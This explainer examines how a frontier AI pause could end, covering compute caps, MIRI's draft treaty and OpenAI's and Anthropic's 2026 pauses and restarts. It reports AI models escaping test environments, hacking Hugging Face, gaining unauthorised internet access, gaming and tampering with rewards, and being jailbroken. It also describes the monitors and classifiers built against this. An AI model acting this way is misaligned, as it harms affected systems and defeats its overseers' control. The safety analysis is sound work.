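# How a pause on frontier AI development would end: conditions for resuming, staged relaxation and the power to reimpose limits

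## What a frontier AI pause is and what its end could mean

A pause on frontier AI development is an agreed or imposed halt to, or limit on, training the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Its supporters mostly want to give researchers time to learn how to make such models safe and governments time to prepare for what the models can do. No pause currently binds any state. The closest examples are voluntary. OpenAI stopped training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic has delayed training its next model until at least January 2027, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

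Proposals for something larger have mostly left the ending for later. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a workshop paper on this problem, observes that early work naturally concentrated on the restrictions, and that some people see the lack of consensus about the ending as a barrier to any agreement. That seems plausible, since a government asked to give up something valuable will want to know when it gets it back.

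### What a compute cap limits

A current AI model is a large collection of numbers called weights, and a frontier model has hundreds of billions to trillions of them. In pre-training, a program feeds the model enormous amounts of text and other data and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve the model's predictions. Post-training then adapts the model with further runs, for example to make it follow instructions. Training uses thousands of specialised chips, and engineers measure its size by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that the chips perform.

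A compute cap is an upper limit on the FLOP that anyone may use to train one model. Proposals favour this limit because larger training runs have been the main source of more capable models, and because AI chips are much easier to find than software. The chips are expensive and come through a narrow supply chain. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty points out that NVIDIA designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

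A compute cap limits capability only indirectly, because FLOP are a stand-in for it. Developers keep finding better algorithms and better data, so a given number of operations produces a more capable model each year. Finke says that a cap would not stop AI progress even if it were below the level companies commonly use. By one estimate, the number of operations needed for a given capability has historically fallen threefold each year. If that continued for five years, a model trained right at an unchanged cap would match one that had needed 243 times as many operations at the start. An unchanged cap therefore allows more "effective compute" over time, the term analysts use for training compute adjusted for better algorithms.

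### The MIRI draft

The most fully worked-out proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has long argued that superintelligent AI could kill everyone. In November 2025 its governance team published a fifteen-article draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty aims to prevent anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until people can do so safely, which the team thinks could take decades. Many people in the field consider MIRI's view of the danger too pessimistic, but the draft is useful even to readers who disagree with MIRI, because it specifies numbers and institutions where other proposals state only intentions.

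| Training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report and no approval |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report of code, data and expected FLOP; American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve; only techniques on an approved list |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Any training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, apart from authorised exceptions such as medical technology |

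Under the draft agreement, any further training of a model that predates it counts as post-training. Companies could keep running their existing models but modify them only modestly.

These numbers are low enough that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 (roughly 4×10²⁴ FLOP) or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (roughly 5×10²⁴) would have broken the ban. MIRI counts about 30 models that had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. The treaty would thus forbid companies from repeating training runs they had already done. Scher and colleagues argue that this is justified because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent, since it made navies scrap dozens of existing capital ships.

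To make the cap enforceable, the draft requires owners to move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 NVIDIA H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s at full speed perform about 1.6×10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. They would reach the lower, monitored threshold in about a week, so the chip rule is far better at preventing evasion of the ban than of the reporting duty. The draft also restricts research into better training algorithms, because of the loosening described above. It calls restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea" but necessary here.

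An Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China, governs the arrangement and acts only by consensus. Other countries join the coalition under the council. A Coalition Technical Body does the daily work and may propose new thresholds, which either council member can veto. In an emergency, its Director-General can immediately change a threshold for thirty days. The parties hold a review conference every three years, and a state that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice.

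Under the draft, the technical body can raise the cap by proposing a higher number, provided neither Washington nor Beijing objects. The draft has no settled test for when the body should do this. It suggests some candidates, such as an established consensus that methods for controlling superintelligence work, but leaves the details open.

### How a pause can end

Under most proposals, a pause would end through planned relaxation, in which the parties agree on a condition and raise the cap once it is met. Finke calls this a relaxation condition and imagines a series of gradual increases. A relaxation condition that ends the agreement for good is a termination condition. The difference between the two is partly one of degree, since a high enough cap restricts nobody. But after a relaxation, the inspectors and the register of chips are still in place, so the parties can lower the cap again,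 whereas after full termination they would have to rebuild the inspection system and the register first.

A pause can also expire. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 between the United States and the Soviet Union was set to last fifteen years, with a possible five-year extension. Its successor, New START, was extended a month before the deadline. Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has since expired. When a pause has an expiry date, the limits end automatically unless somebody acts to keep them, so the burden of acting shifts to those who want the limits to continue.

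Withdrawal is the departure of one party while the agreement continues for the rest. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under a clause that allowed exit when "extraordinary events" had put a party's supreme interests at risk. In a coalition built around two powers, withdrawal by either would probably end the agreement. An agreement collapses when its parties stop obeying it while the text stays in force, so nobody needs to give notice. Several signatories of the Washington Naval Treaty had broken it, in spirit or outright, before Japan gave formal notice. Scher and colleagues foresee a similar danger for their own draft agreement, because leaders who suspect a secret project elsewhere may decide it is safer to drop the agreement and build superintelligence themselves.

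Finke reviewed the exit provisions of arms control and environmental agreements, including the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement. None of them sets criteria for ending the treaty once it has achieved its purpose. The provisions mainly cover states that want to leave before then. Negotiators will therefore find far fewer models for planned relaxation than for withdrawal.

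A pause can end at the wrong time. Premature lifting ends it while the danger remains, and overlong holding keeps it in place after the danger has been dealt with. MIRI's drafters worry far more about premature lifting because they think it could lead to human extinction. They argue that a treaty built for a long pause can always be cut short if leaders later find that a shorter one would do. The harm from overlong holding is easier to overlook because it consists of things that don't happen. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the example of his father, who died of a disease a few years before medicine found a cure.

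A government cannot simply decide whether it would rather end a pause too early or too late and plan accordingly, because nobody observes the danger directly and the parties to the pause may disagree about it. One party may conclude that the pause has outlived its purpose while another is sure that lifting it would be reckless. If the first party withdraws, the pause ends early, even if it was meant to err on the side of lasting too long.

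### Four tests for a relaxation condition

Finke proposes four tests for judging a relaxation condition:

- Accuracy: the condition is met when the risks really have been addressed, and only then, even if interested parties are trying to force it or block it.
- Verifiability: everyone can tell whether the condition has been met, on evidence that all signatories trust.
- Preservation of sovereignty: a state keeps a plausible way out if its own view of the risks and benefits changes.
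- Precedent: earlier agreements have used the same kind of condition successfully.

Finke assumes that China and the NATO states have signed a compute cap, that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and that no signatory can switch off another's chips. Reputation would then be the main thing making a great power keep its word. On these assumptions, which affect the ranking, Finke puts accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, and grades seven kinds of condition.

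| Kind of condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Expiry on a fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No recent harm from AI | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global project builds frontier AI | Medium | High | Low | Low |
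| Sufficient preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Deference (conditions written later) | N/A | N/A | High | Medium |

Under the general law of treaties, an agreement without any relaxation condition can still end if all parties consent. In the table, "preparedness" covers both safety research and society's ability to absorb the effects of AI. The global project would replace competing companies with a single, jointly supervised developer. Deference means that the parties impose the limits now and have someone later work out the conditions for relaxing them. Finke recommends combining this with a fixed first period.

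These are one author's qualitative judgements, and a few are debatable. Finke rates the precedent for having no condition as low in the text, but the table lists it as medium. The medium rating for the verifiability of preparedness also looks generous, since Finke calls how to determine preparedness an open problem. But the pattern would hold even if some of the ratings changed. No kind of condition scores high on both accuracy and verifiability, and the only one with high accuracy is the one people would find hardest to agree had been met.

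The parties care about the danger from models that nobody has trained yet, and no instrument measures that. A treaty could let the cap rise once "the risk of losing control of more powerful models is acceptably low". That condition states exactly what the parties care about, but two honest governments could argue for years over whether it had been met. Negotiators therefore have to substitute something observable, and no substitute tracks the danger exactly. For example, a repository that Finke cites counted 370 AI-related incidents in 2025, 211 of them caused by malicious actors. States could agree to raise the cap once the yearly count fell below 50, and they could check whether it had. But during a pause the incidents would come from models under the cap, so a low count would be weak evidence about the models above it.

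The compute cap has the same flaw, because it limits a measurable quantity as a proxy for a danger. Finke points out that a ban aimed directly at dangerous abilities, such as autonomous self-replication, might need no relaxation condition, because it would never restrict anything harmless. Nobody can yet define such abilities precisely enough to stop people from finding loopholes, so for now the realistic choice is a crude limit with a rule for changing it.

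### How the exit question arose

In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, made the first widely known call for a pause. It asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but they carried on. Amodei now writes that the idea made little sense at the time because the models were too weak to show the behaviour that safety researchers needed to study, so nobody could say what to do with the extra months. Amodei thinks an additional year or two would be worth a great deal today. If that is right, the proper length of a pause depends on what research can achieve during it and can't be settled by choosing a date.

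In June 2026, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI development, in a statement reported by The Irish Times (2026). The company said a meaningful pause would need agreement among several well-resourced laboratories, and rules on what would trigger it, what would lift it and who would oversee it. Anthropic did not propose those rules but promised to convene discussions.

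A month later, more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories, including Amodei, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down yet (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement followed an incident in which OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

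By September, the laboratories' leaders wanted a slowdown. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary one along with mandatory safety rules, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). Amodei's essay followed within days, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, quickly agreed with it, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei explicitly distinguishes pacing from stopping. He wants outside evaluators working inside the companies, then common limits among democracies, then whatever authoritarian governments will accept. The most ambitious international version, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026), is a "speed limit" on AI that builds its own successors. A speed limit can be relaxed gradually, but somebody still has to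 decide when a faster rate is safe.

The proposals met resistance. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to concentrate power in Anthropic. China called the idea a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. President Trump also pushed back. On September 29, the White House and six AI companies concluded a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

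A state visit in September produced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but by October 2 Trump was rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Finke's ranking of the four tests assumes that governments fear AI about as much as their predecessors feared nuclear war in the 1960s. A White House that prefers self-policing is less worried than that, and Finke expects less worried governments to give more weight to sovereignty, verifiability and precedent.

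On November 30 both companies went further. Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed legislation to slow it instead. Anthropic will also try a 14-day wait before it uses any new frontier-advancing model for research into making later models more capable. OpenAI proposed a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. According to the Chinese business news report *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (Yicai, 2026), the limit would move as safety techniques mature, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. This is a relaxation condition in Finke's sense, and it aims at accuracy. It would be hard to verify because there is no agreed unit for how far a model's intelligence exceeds a person's.

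## How OpenAI and Anthropic restarted training after their 2026 pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused part of their training in 2026 and later resumed it, so they offer some practical experience with conditions for relaxing a pause. Each company set its own conditions and decided for itself when it had met them. They still had to settle questions that a treaty would also raise, such as which work to resume first and what to check beforehand.

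Most of the training that OpenAI and Anthropic paused was reinforcement learning (RL), a kind of post-training in which a model learns tasks by trial and error and receives a reward when it succeeds. Each task has an "environment", the software that contains the task, the tools the model may use and the rule for scoring it. Many of these tools let the model run code, so it can do harm during training, before anyone releases it.

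### OpenAI's first pause

After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more limited form of code execution. Staff then reviewed each workload (a computing job, such as a training run or an evaluation) to decide whether it could safely resume, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Some resumed under new controls, and others needed further changes first.

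On August 7 the company announced a second reason to hold work back. Its tests suggested that Astra, a model then in development, might be able to find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI classes that ability as "Critical" under its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy from 2023. Forlini reported that the policy committed the company to pausing development at that point. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), the company said it was pausing any Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and promised to have government agencies and safety organisations test the model.

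On August 18 OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued during the pause. But OpenAI was still holding back a significant number of Astra workloads until engineers had moved them into more secure computing environments.

Work on safety and alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) restarted first. That order seems right because much safety research requires a running model, so a pause that stops everything also stops the research that could justify ending it.

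The new standard required stronger isolation for any job that ran code written by a model, and a single compromised job was no longer supposed to be able to open a way to the internet. OpenAI also required monitoring of all RL and evaluations in which its stronger models used tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at each step and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more computing power. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting worrying activity. Staff are expected to pause the job if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false.

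OpenAI estimated that this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference (running of the model) being monitored. It therefore resumed training with permanently higher compute needs than before the pause, and a rival that skipped the monitoring could run its models about a fifth more on the same chips. Any agreement that let training resume under such a standard would have to check that every developer was doing the monitoring.

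### The largest run

OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold after the two weeks ended. The company said it first wanted to assess how its models behaved in smaller runs, validate its safeguards and establish "more evidence of alignment". Sam Altman told the journalist Alex Heath, in remarks quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, that the company was slowing down because its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment".

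OpenAI went ahead with the run on August 28, ten days after announcing that it was on hold. It disclosed this on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) and said it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

It is hard to tell from outside whether OpenAI had met its own condition, partly because it had not said in August how much evidence of alignment would be enough. The September post reported some good results for Astra. In one set of simulated tests, researchers gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. But OpenAI offered these results in support of releasing Astra, and the large run was meant to train later versions of it.

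OpenAI said it restarted training because new safety and security requirements for the training environment were in place. This explanation does not address the model's behaviour, which the August condition also covered. OpenAI may have had alignment evidence that it did not publish, but without that evidence outsiders cannot tell whether it met its condition or replaced it with an easier one.

OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It had good reasons to do this, since most of the document dated from 2023 and models were now reaching thresholds that had once been hypothetical, but it was revising the rules while waiting to resume the paused run.

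### OpenAI's second pause

On September 20, just over three weeks after the large run restarted, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access it was not supposed to have. (The Reuters report *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, carried by KSL, gives the date as September 2.) On September 25 OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its latest models, and any internal use of them with tools. ChatGPT and the public API kept running, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (千龙网, 2026).

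OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", as quoted in KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Read literally, this condition depends on the company's own confidence, which nobody else could have checked. OpenAI also said it expected to pause again as AI developed and new problems emerged.

OpenAI resumed training on October 1, after a six-day pause. By then it had barred internet access during frontier training. It had also set teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments, and had fixed the previously unknown flaws they found, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Of the checks either company described, this comes closest to a test that could have produced a clear failure. The flaws it uncovered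 suggest that the hardening in August was incomplete.

The public learned of the restart on October 23, more than three weeks later. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that evaluate AI safety, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards. The groups had not verified the fixes, BNN Bloomberg reported.

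OpenAI decided to abandon the run involved in the September incident and begin a new one with more alignment measures, 千龙网 reported. The report does not identify the abandoned run, which could be the large one from August. Anthropic had discarded only three days of training in February, when its model Mythos Preview began to show signs of gaming its rewards. It resumed from a copy saved before the behaviour began.

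These decisions raise the question of which model a developer should be allowed to resume from, which discussions of relaxation conditions tend to skip. It can continue training the model it had when the pause began, go back to an older copy or start from scratch. If a model picked up dangerous habits before the pause, continuing from the same weights would carry them into the resumed training. A treaty could allow new training runs above the old cap and still forbid developers from continuing to train particular models.

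### Who could say no at OpenAI

Three days before the October restart, OpenAI published guidelines on who should approve such decisions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power rely on such arguments, but OpenAI called them an aspiration for AI because each new level of capability can bring unanticipated behaviour.

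*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese financial journalist 卜, describes the procedure in detail. The team responsible for the run writes the safety case. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in it and estimates the risk separately, and the first team must respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist, the head of safety and a research head or vice-president, review the result, and each can veto the run. Internal oversight bodies, such as OpenAI's safety and security committee, get access to the documents, and auditors must be able to check the claims. If somebody later finds a flaw that could invalidate the safety case, the company must activate a plan for pausing every affected run.

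Letting any one reviewer veto a restart makes it harder to restart than to stay paused, which is a sensible precaution against lifting a pause too early. But the reviewers are senior people at the company that wants to do the training run, which weakens the precaution. OpenAI was still introducing the procedure in late September. BNN Bloomberg's and KSL's reports on the October restart mention the new safeguards and the break-out tests but no safety case, so it is unclear whether that restart went through the new procedure.

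### Anthropic's April freeze

Anthropic had begun its pause earlier and more quietly. By the spring of 2026 it was producing RL environments faster than its staff could vet them. Some rewarded cheating, and others contained tasks that a model could not solve honestly. Anthropic also discovered that in some runs it had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which developers avoid because it may teach a model to hide what it is doing.

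In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production RL environments for roughly a month (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic, 2026). This was a weaker measure than stopping training, and Anthropic did not say that all RL stopped. Engineers rebuilt the underlying software and the review process, while the people who had made each environment tested and repaired it. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix and reinstated them only after repair. Every repaired environment had to be recertified before it could be used in another training run.

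Anthropic later deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or that reviewers had found to be exploitable. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it would tamper with its own reward. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. Flawed environments can therefore cause serious misbehaviour, so certifying environments is a reasonable condition for relaxing a pause. However, the experiment used a high concentration of bad environments, and Anthropic does not think cheating in training is the only cause of misalignment.

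The certification process also made mistakes. Automated monitors correctly flagged some flawed environments, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so those environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The monitors missed other flawed environments. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

Anthropic began a separate security effort the same month. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, rotated some researchers into similar roles and stopped developing most new product features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic did not list the criteria in its account, but it acknowledged that the work had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. The incidents it disclosed in July came from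 those evaluations. The exit criteria did not cover that risk, so teams could meet all of them without addressing it.

### Anthropic's pauses after July

In July and August, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that Claude models had taken unauthorised actions on real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also paused the higher-risk RL environments for those models for several weeks. The company told Axios it wanted time to install real-time monitoring and harden its test environments (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). Anthropic had previously argued that it had no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safety guardrails. In February it had retreated from a pledge to pause, as The Next Web's *OpenAI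 is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* notes.

For evaluations, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks an apparent escape attempt before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. It adapted the classifier for reinforcement learning (RL) because a model in training might otherwise learn to evade the monitoring. By August 31 most RL had resumed. Some high-risk environments still needed human review, and others needed an updated classifier.

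Anthropic also asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to certain practices, including cutting off internet access by default, verifying the isolation before every evaluation and having each run monitored in real time. Outside evaluations resumed on those terms. In this case the condition for resuming applied to several organisations at once, as it would in a treaty, but Anthropic controlled access to the models and could refuse anyone who did not agree.

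| Pause | What stopped | What continued | Condition for resuming | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–August | RL on the latest models meant for deployment, for two weeks; Astra work below the new security standard | Smaller runs, other research, customer products | Isolation and monitoring, workload by workload | Gradual return, safety work first |
| OpenAI's largest run | One planned RL run | Smaller-scale training and evaluations | "More evidence of alignment" and validated safeguards | Restart on August 28 |
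| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use of the latest models | ChatGPT and the public interface | Confidence in additional safeguards | Restart on October 1; one run abandoned |
| Anthropic, April | Changes to RL environments, for about a month | Testing and repair of environments | Repair and new certification | More than 10% flagged; some flaws missed |
| Anthropic, after July | Higher-risk RL environments, for several weeks; cybersecurity evaluations | Lower-risk environments | Real-time monitoring and hardened test environments | Most RL back by August 31; some environments still waiting |

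### From company restarts to an international pause

In every row of the table, the company itself decided when to resume. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards. Adler called the slowdowns a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. He also thought serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

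The most useful lesson for an international agreement is probably that different kinds of training can resume at different times. OpenAI and Anthropic sorted their work by risk and let each part resume when it met a standard, so safety research restarted early and the most worrying work stayed on hold longest. Proposals for a pause usually involve raising a single compute cap for everyone. The MIRI draft would already allow training to resume in parts, since its inspectors would approve mid-sized runs one at a time.

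But reviewing work piece by piece takes a lot of labour and access. Anthropic's own reviewers fell behind and dismissed valid warnings, even though they worked for the company and could inspect everything. Foreign inspectors would know less about each workload, and the company would have more reason to hide things from them. They could probably confirm that a monitoring system was running, but judging whether a training environment rewards cheating would be much harder and might require more access to trade secrets than Washington or Beijing would grant.

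Announcements would also have to come sooner. OpenAI revealed the restart of its largest run after four days and the October restart after 22 days. Anthropic described its April freeze at the end of August. Such delays do little harm when a company is only keeping a promise to itself. Between rival states, a restart discovered three weeks late would look like cheating even if the state that restarted had met every condition.

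The September incident happened soon after OpenAI had declared its new requirements in place, so those requirements did not prevent every unauthorised action. By the company's account, the model's access was limited and brief, and OpenAI responded by stopping again. This could mean that OpenAI lifted the first pause too early, or that restarting under close watch works tolerably well, and two restarts at one company are too little evidence to tell which.

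These pauses lasted days or weeks, so they are weak evidence about whether limits could be kept in place for years. OpenAI reported great cost and delays, but experts told Forlini that the computing used to investigate the July break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is small for a company reportedly preparing a trillion-dollar stock offering. Competitors kept training throughout, which gave each company a reason to resume quickly. A pause covering all of them would partly remove that reason.

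The companies also had an easier problem to solve, because they were mostly responding to faults that engineers could find and repair, such as poor isolation, missing monitors and badly designed tasks. The international pause that MIRI wants would last until there was a way to control AI much smarter than people, and nobody yet knows what work that would require.

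## Alignment and interpretability results as conditions for resuming

People who want a pause to end on technical grounds look mainly to alignment and interpretability research. Alignment research tries to make models behave as intended, even when nobody is checking them. Interpretability research tries to work out how a model arrives at its outputs from the numbers inside it. Both fields exist because nobody writes a model's behaviour line by line, and an honest model can earn the same score in training as one that has learned to please the grader.

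Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, would lift a halt once humanity had "justified confidence" that advanced AI development would not cause a catastrophe. They expect this to take years or decades and write that the field lacks even a theoretical roadmap for it. A treaty needs a narrower test, and Finke suggests that the parties could ask a council of experts to judge solutions to a list of specific problems, modelled on the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. The main candidates are a proof that a model is safe, a demonstration that outsiders cannot misuse it, a full account of its inner workings, and a safety case for the whole system. Finke does not recommend any particular technical condition and warns that no single one would be enough.

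### Provable guarantees

The most demanding condition would require a mathematical proof that a model cannot do certain harmful things, or that it does them with at most a stated probability. Finke treats a 2023 paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro as representative of this approach and cites a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues as a broader overview. Tegmark and Omohundro would first use interpretability to extract the algorithm a neural network has learned, then write the safety requirements in a formal language and attach a proof that the algorithm meets them.

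A computer can check such a proof quickly, even if it was very hard to find. Chinese inspectors could therefore check an American company's proof without trusting the company, which no other technical condition allows. Finke suggests requiring the method to work on systems that could deliver a significant share of the economic benefit of unrestricted AI. Otherwise, a developer could meet the condition with a trivially simple system.

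Writing proofs became much faster in 2026. Anthropic's Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, working largely on its own. By November a newer version had done it in 30 hours, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Engineers can use the same kind of proof checker to prove properties of software from its code, such as that a program never reads another program's memory. Few programs have such proofs because they used to take so much expert labour, so faster proof-writing should make them more common.

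These advances apply to ordinary code, where an engineer can state the purpose of each part. A trained model is a fairly short program that multiplies enormous tables of numbers. Engineers could prove that the program multiplies correctly without knowing what the numbers make the model do. Only the extraction step can reveal that, and nobody has extracted the full algorithm of a frontier model. Finke notes that many people in AI development consider provably safe systems intractable.

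Even a complete proof would cover only the requirement as written, and nobody has a formal definition of "harmful". Proofs may do more good in the software that confines a model. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a sealed test environment through an unknown software flaw, and a proof can rule out many flaws of that kind. But proving the isolation software correct would not have prevented the incidents that Anthropic disclosed the same month. Someone had left internet access open in an outside evaluator's environment, so, as Anthropic pointed out, the models did not have to hack their way out.

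### Resistance to misuse

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Researchers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every forbidden question in a field, because someone trying to build a weapon needs help with many steps. As a condition for resuming, Finke suggests that a developer must produce a capable system that gives no harmful output while well-paid testers attack it for a fixed time.

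The template for this condition is an experiment in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The team guarded one of Anthropic's models with classifiers, which are separate models that read the questions and answers and block dangerous ones. Over two months, 183 active testers, who could earn up to $15,000, tried to make the guarded model answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team's central estimate of the testing time was 4,720 hours, though the usual figure is a more cautious 3,000. No tester found a method that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, testers did extract some harmful information, and the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

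Anthropic then invited the public to try to get an improved version to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Finke writes that several testers broke it within five days. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), it held for the first five days, and four participants got through all eight questions on the sixth and seventh. One of the four had a universal jailbreak. Participants could see from an automatic grader whether each answer was detailed enough, an advantage criminals would lack. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged during the challenge, though it could patch them in real use.

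Defences have improved since then. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that more than 1,700 hours of attacks on a newer design produced no universal jailbreak, and that the design refuses only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. OpenAI reported that, without counting any outside classifiers, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of hacking-related jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

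But determined experts still find ways past the safeguards. The bounty programme for an intermediate design in Cunningham and colleagues' paper also produced no universal jailbreak, but specialists outside the programme then found some with automated tools and a lot of effort. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Its experts needed 10 minutes to break one leading system and more than seven hours to break another released six months later. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

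The US government has already used jailbreak resistance as a condition for lifting a restriction, though the restriction applied to the use of models rather than their training. On June 12, 2026, it imposed export controls on Anthropic's new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers could get Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic switched both models off for everybody because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's objection that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks and that requiring this would essentially stop all new launches. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic had trained a classifier against the reported technique and a federal testing centre had stress-tested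 the new safeguards.

That classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, while CyberScoop gives 99.9%. The difference matters against a patient attacker. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. At 0.1% per attempt, that chance is about 10%. Both figures cover only one known technique, and an unknown number of others may exist.

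A treaty could tolerate minor jailbreaks and forbid serious ones, but the industry has no agreed way to tell them apart. Anthropic has proposed a draft scale from 0 to 4 for rating hacking-related jailbreaks. The score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. In September, Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, the top level, for its model Fable 5.1.

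The scale would make a strange condition for relaxing a pause, because it measures danger relative to the tools attackers already have. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that exposes a famous software flaw scores high in the year the flaw became known and zero today, because every scanner now detects it. A model could therefore start to meet the condition without any change in its behaviour, only because dangerous abilities had spread elsewhere.

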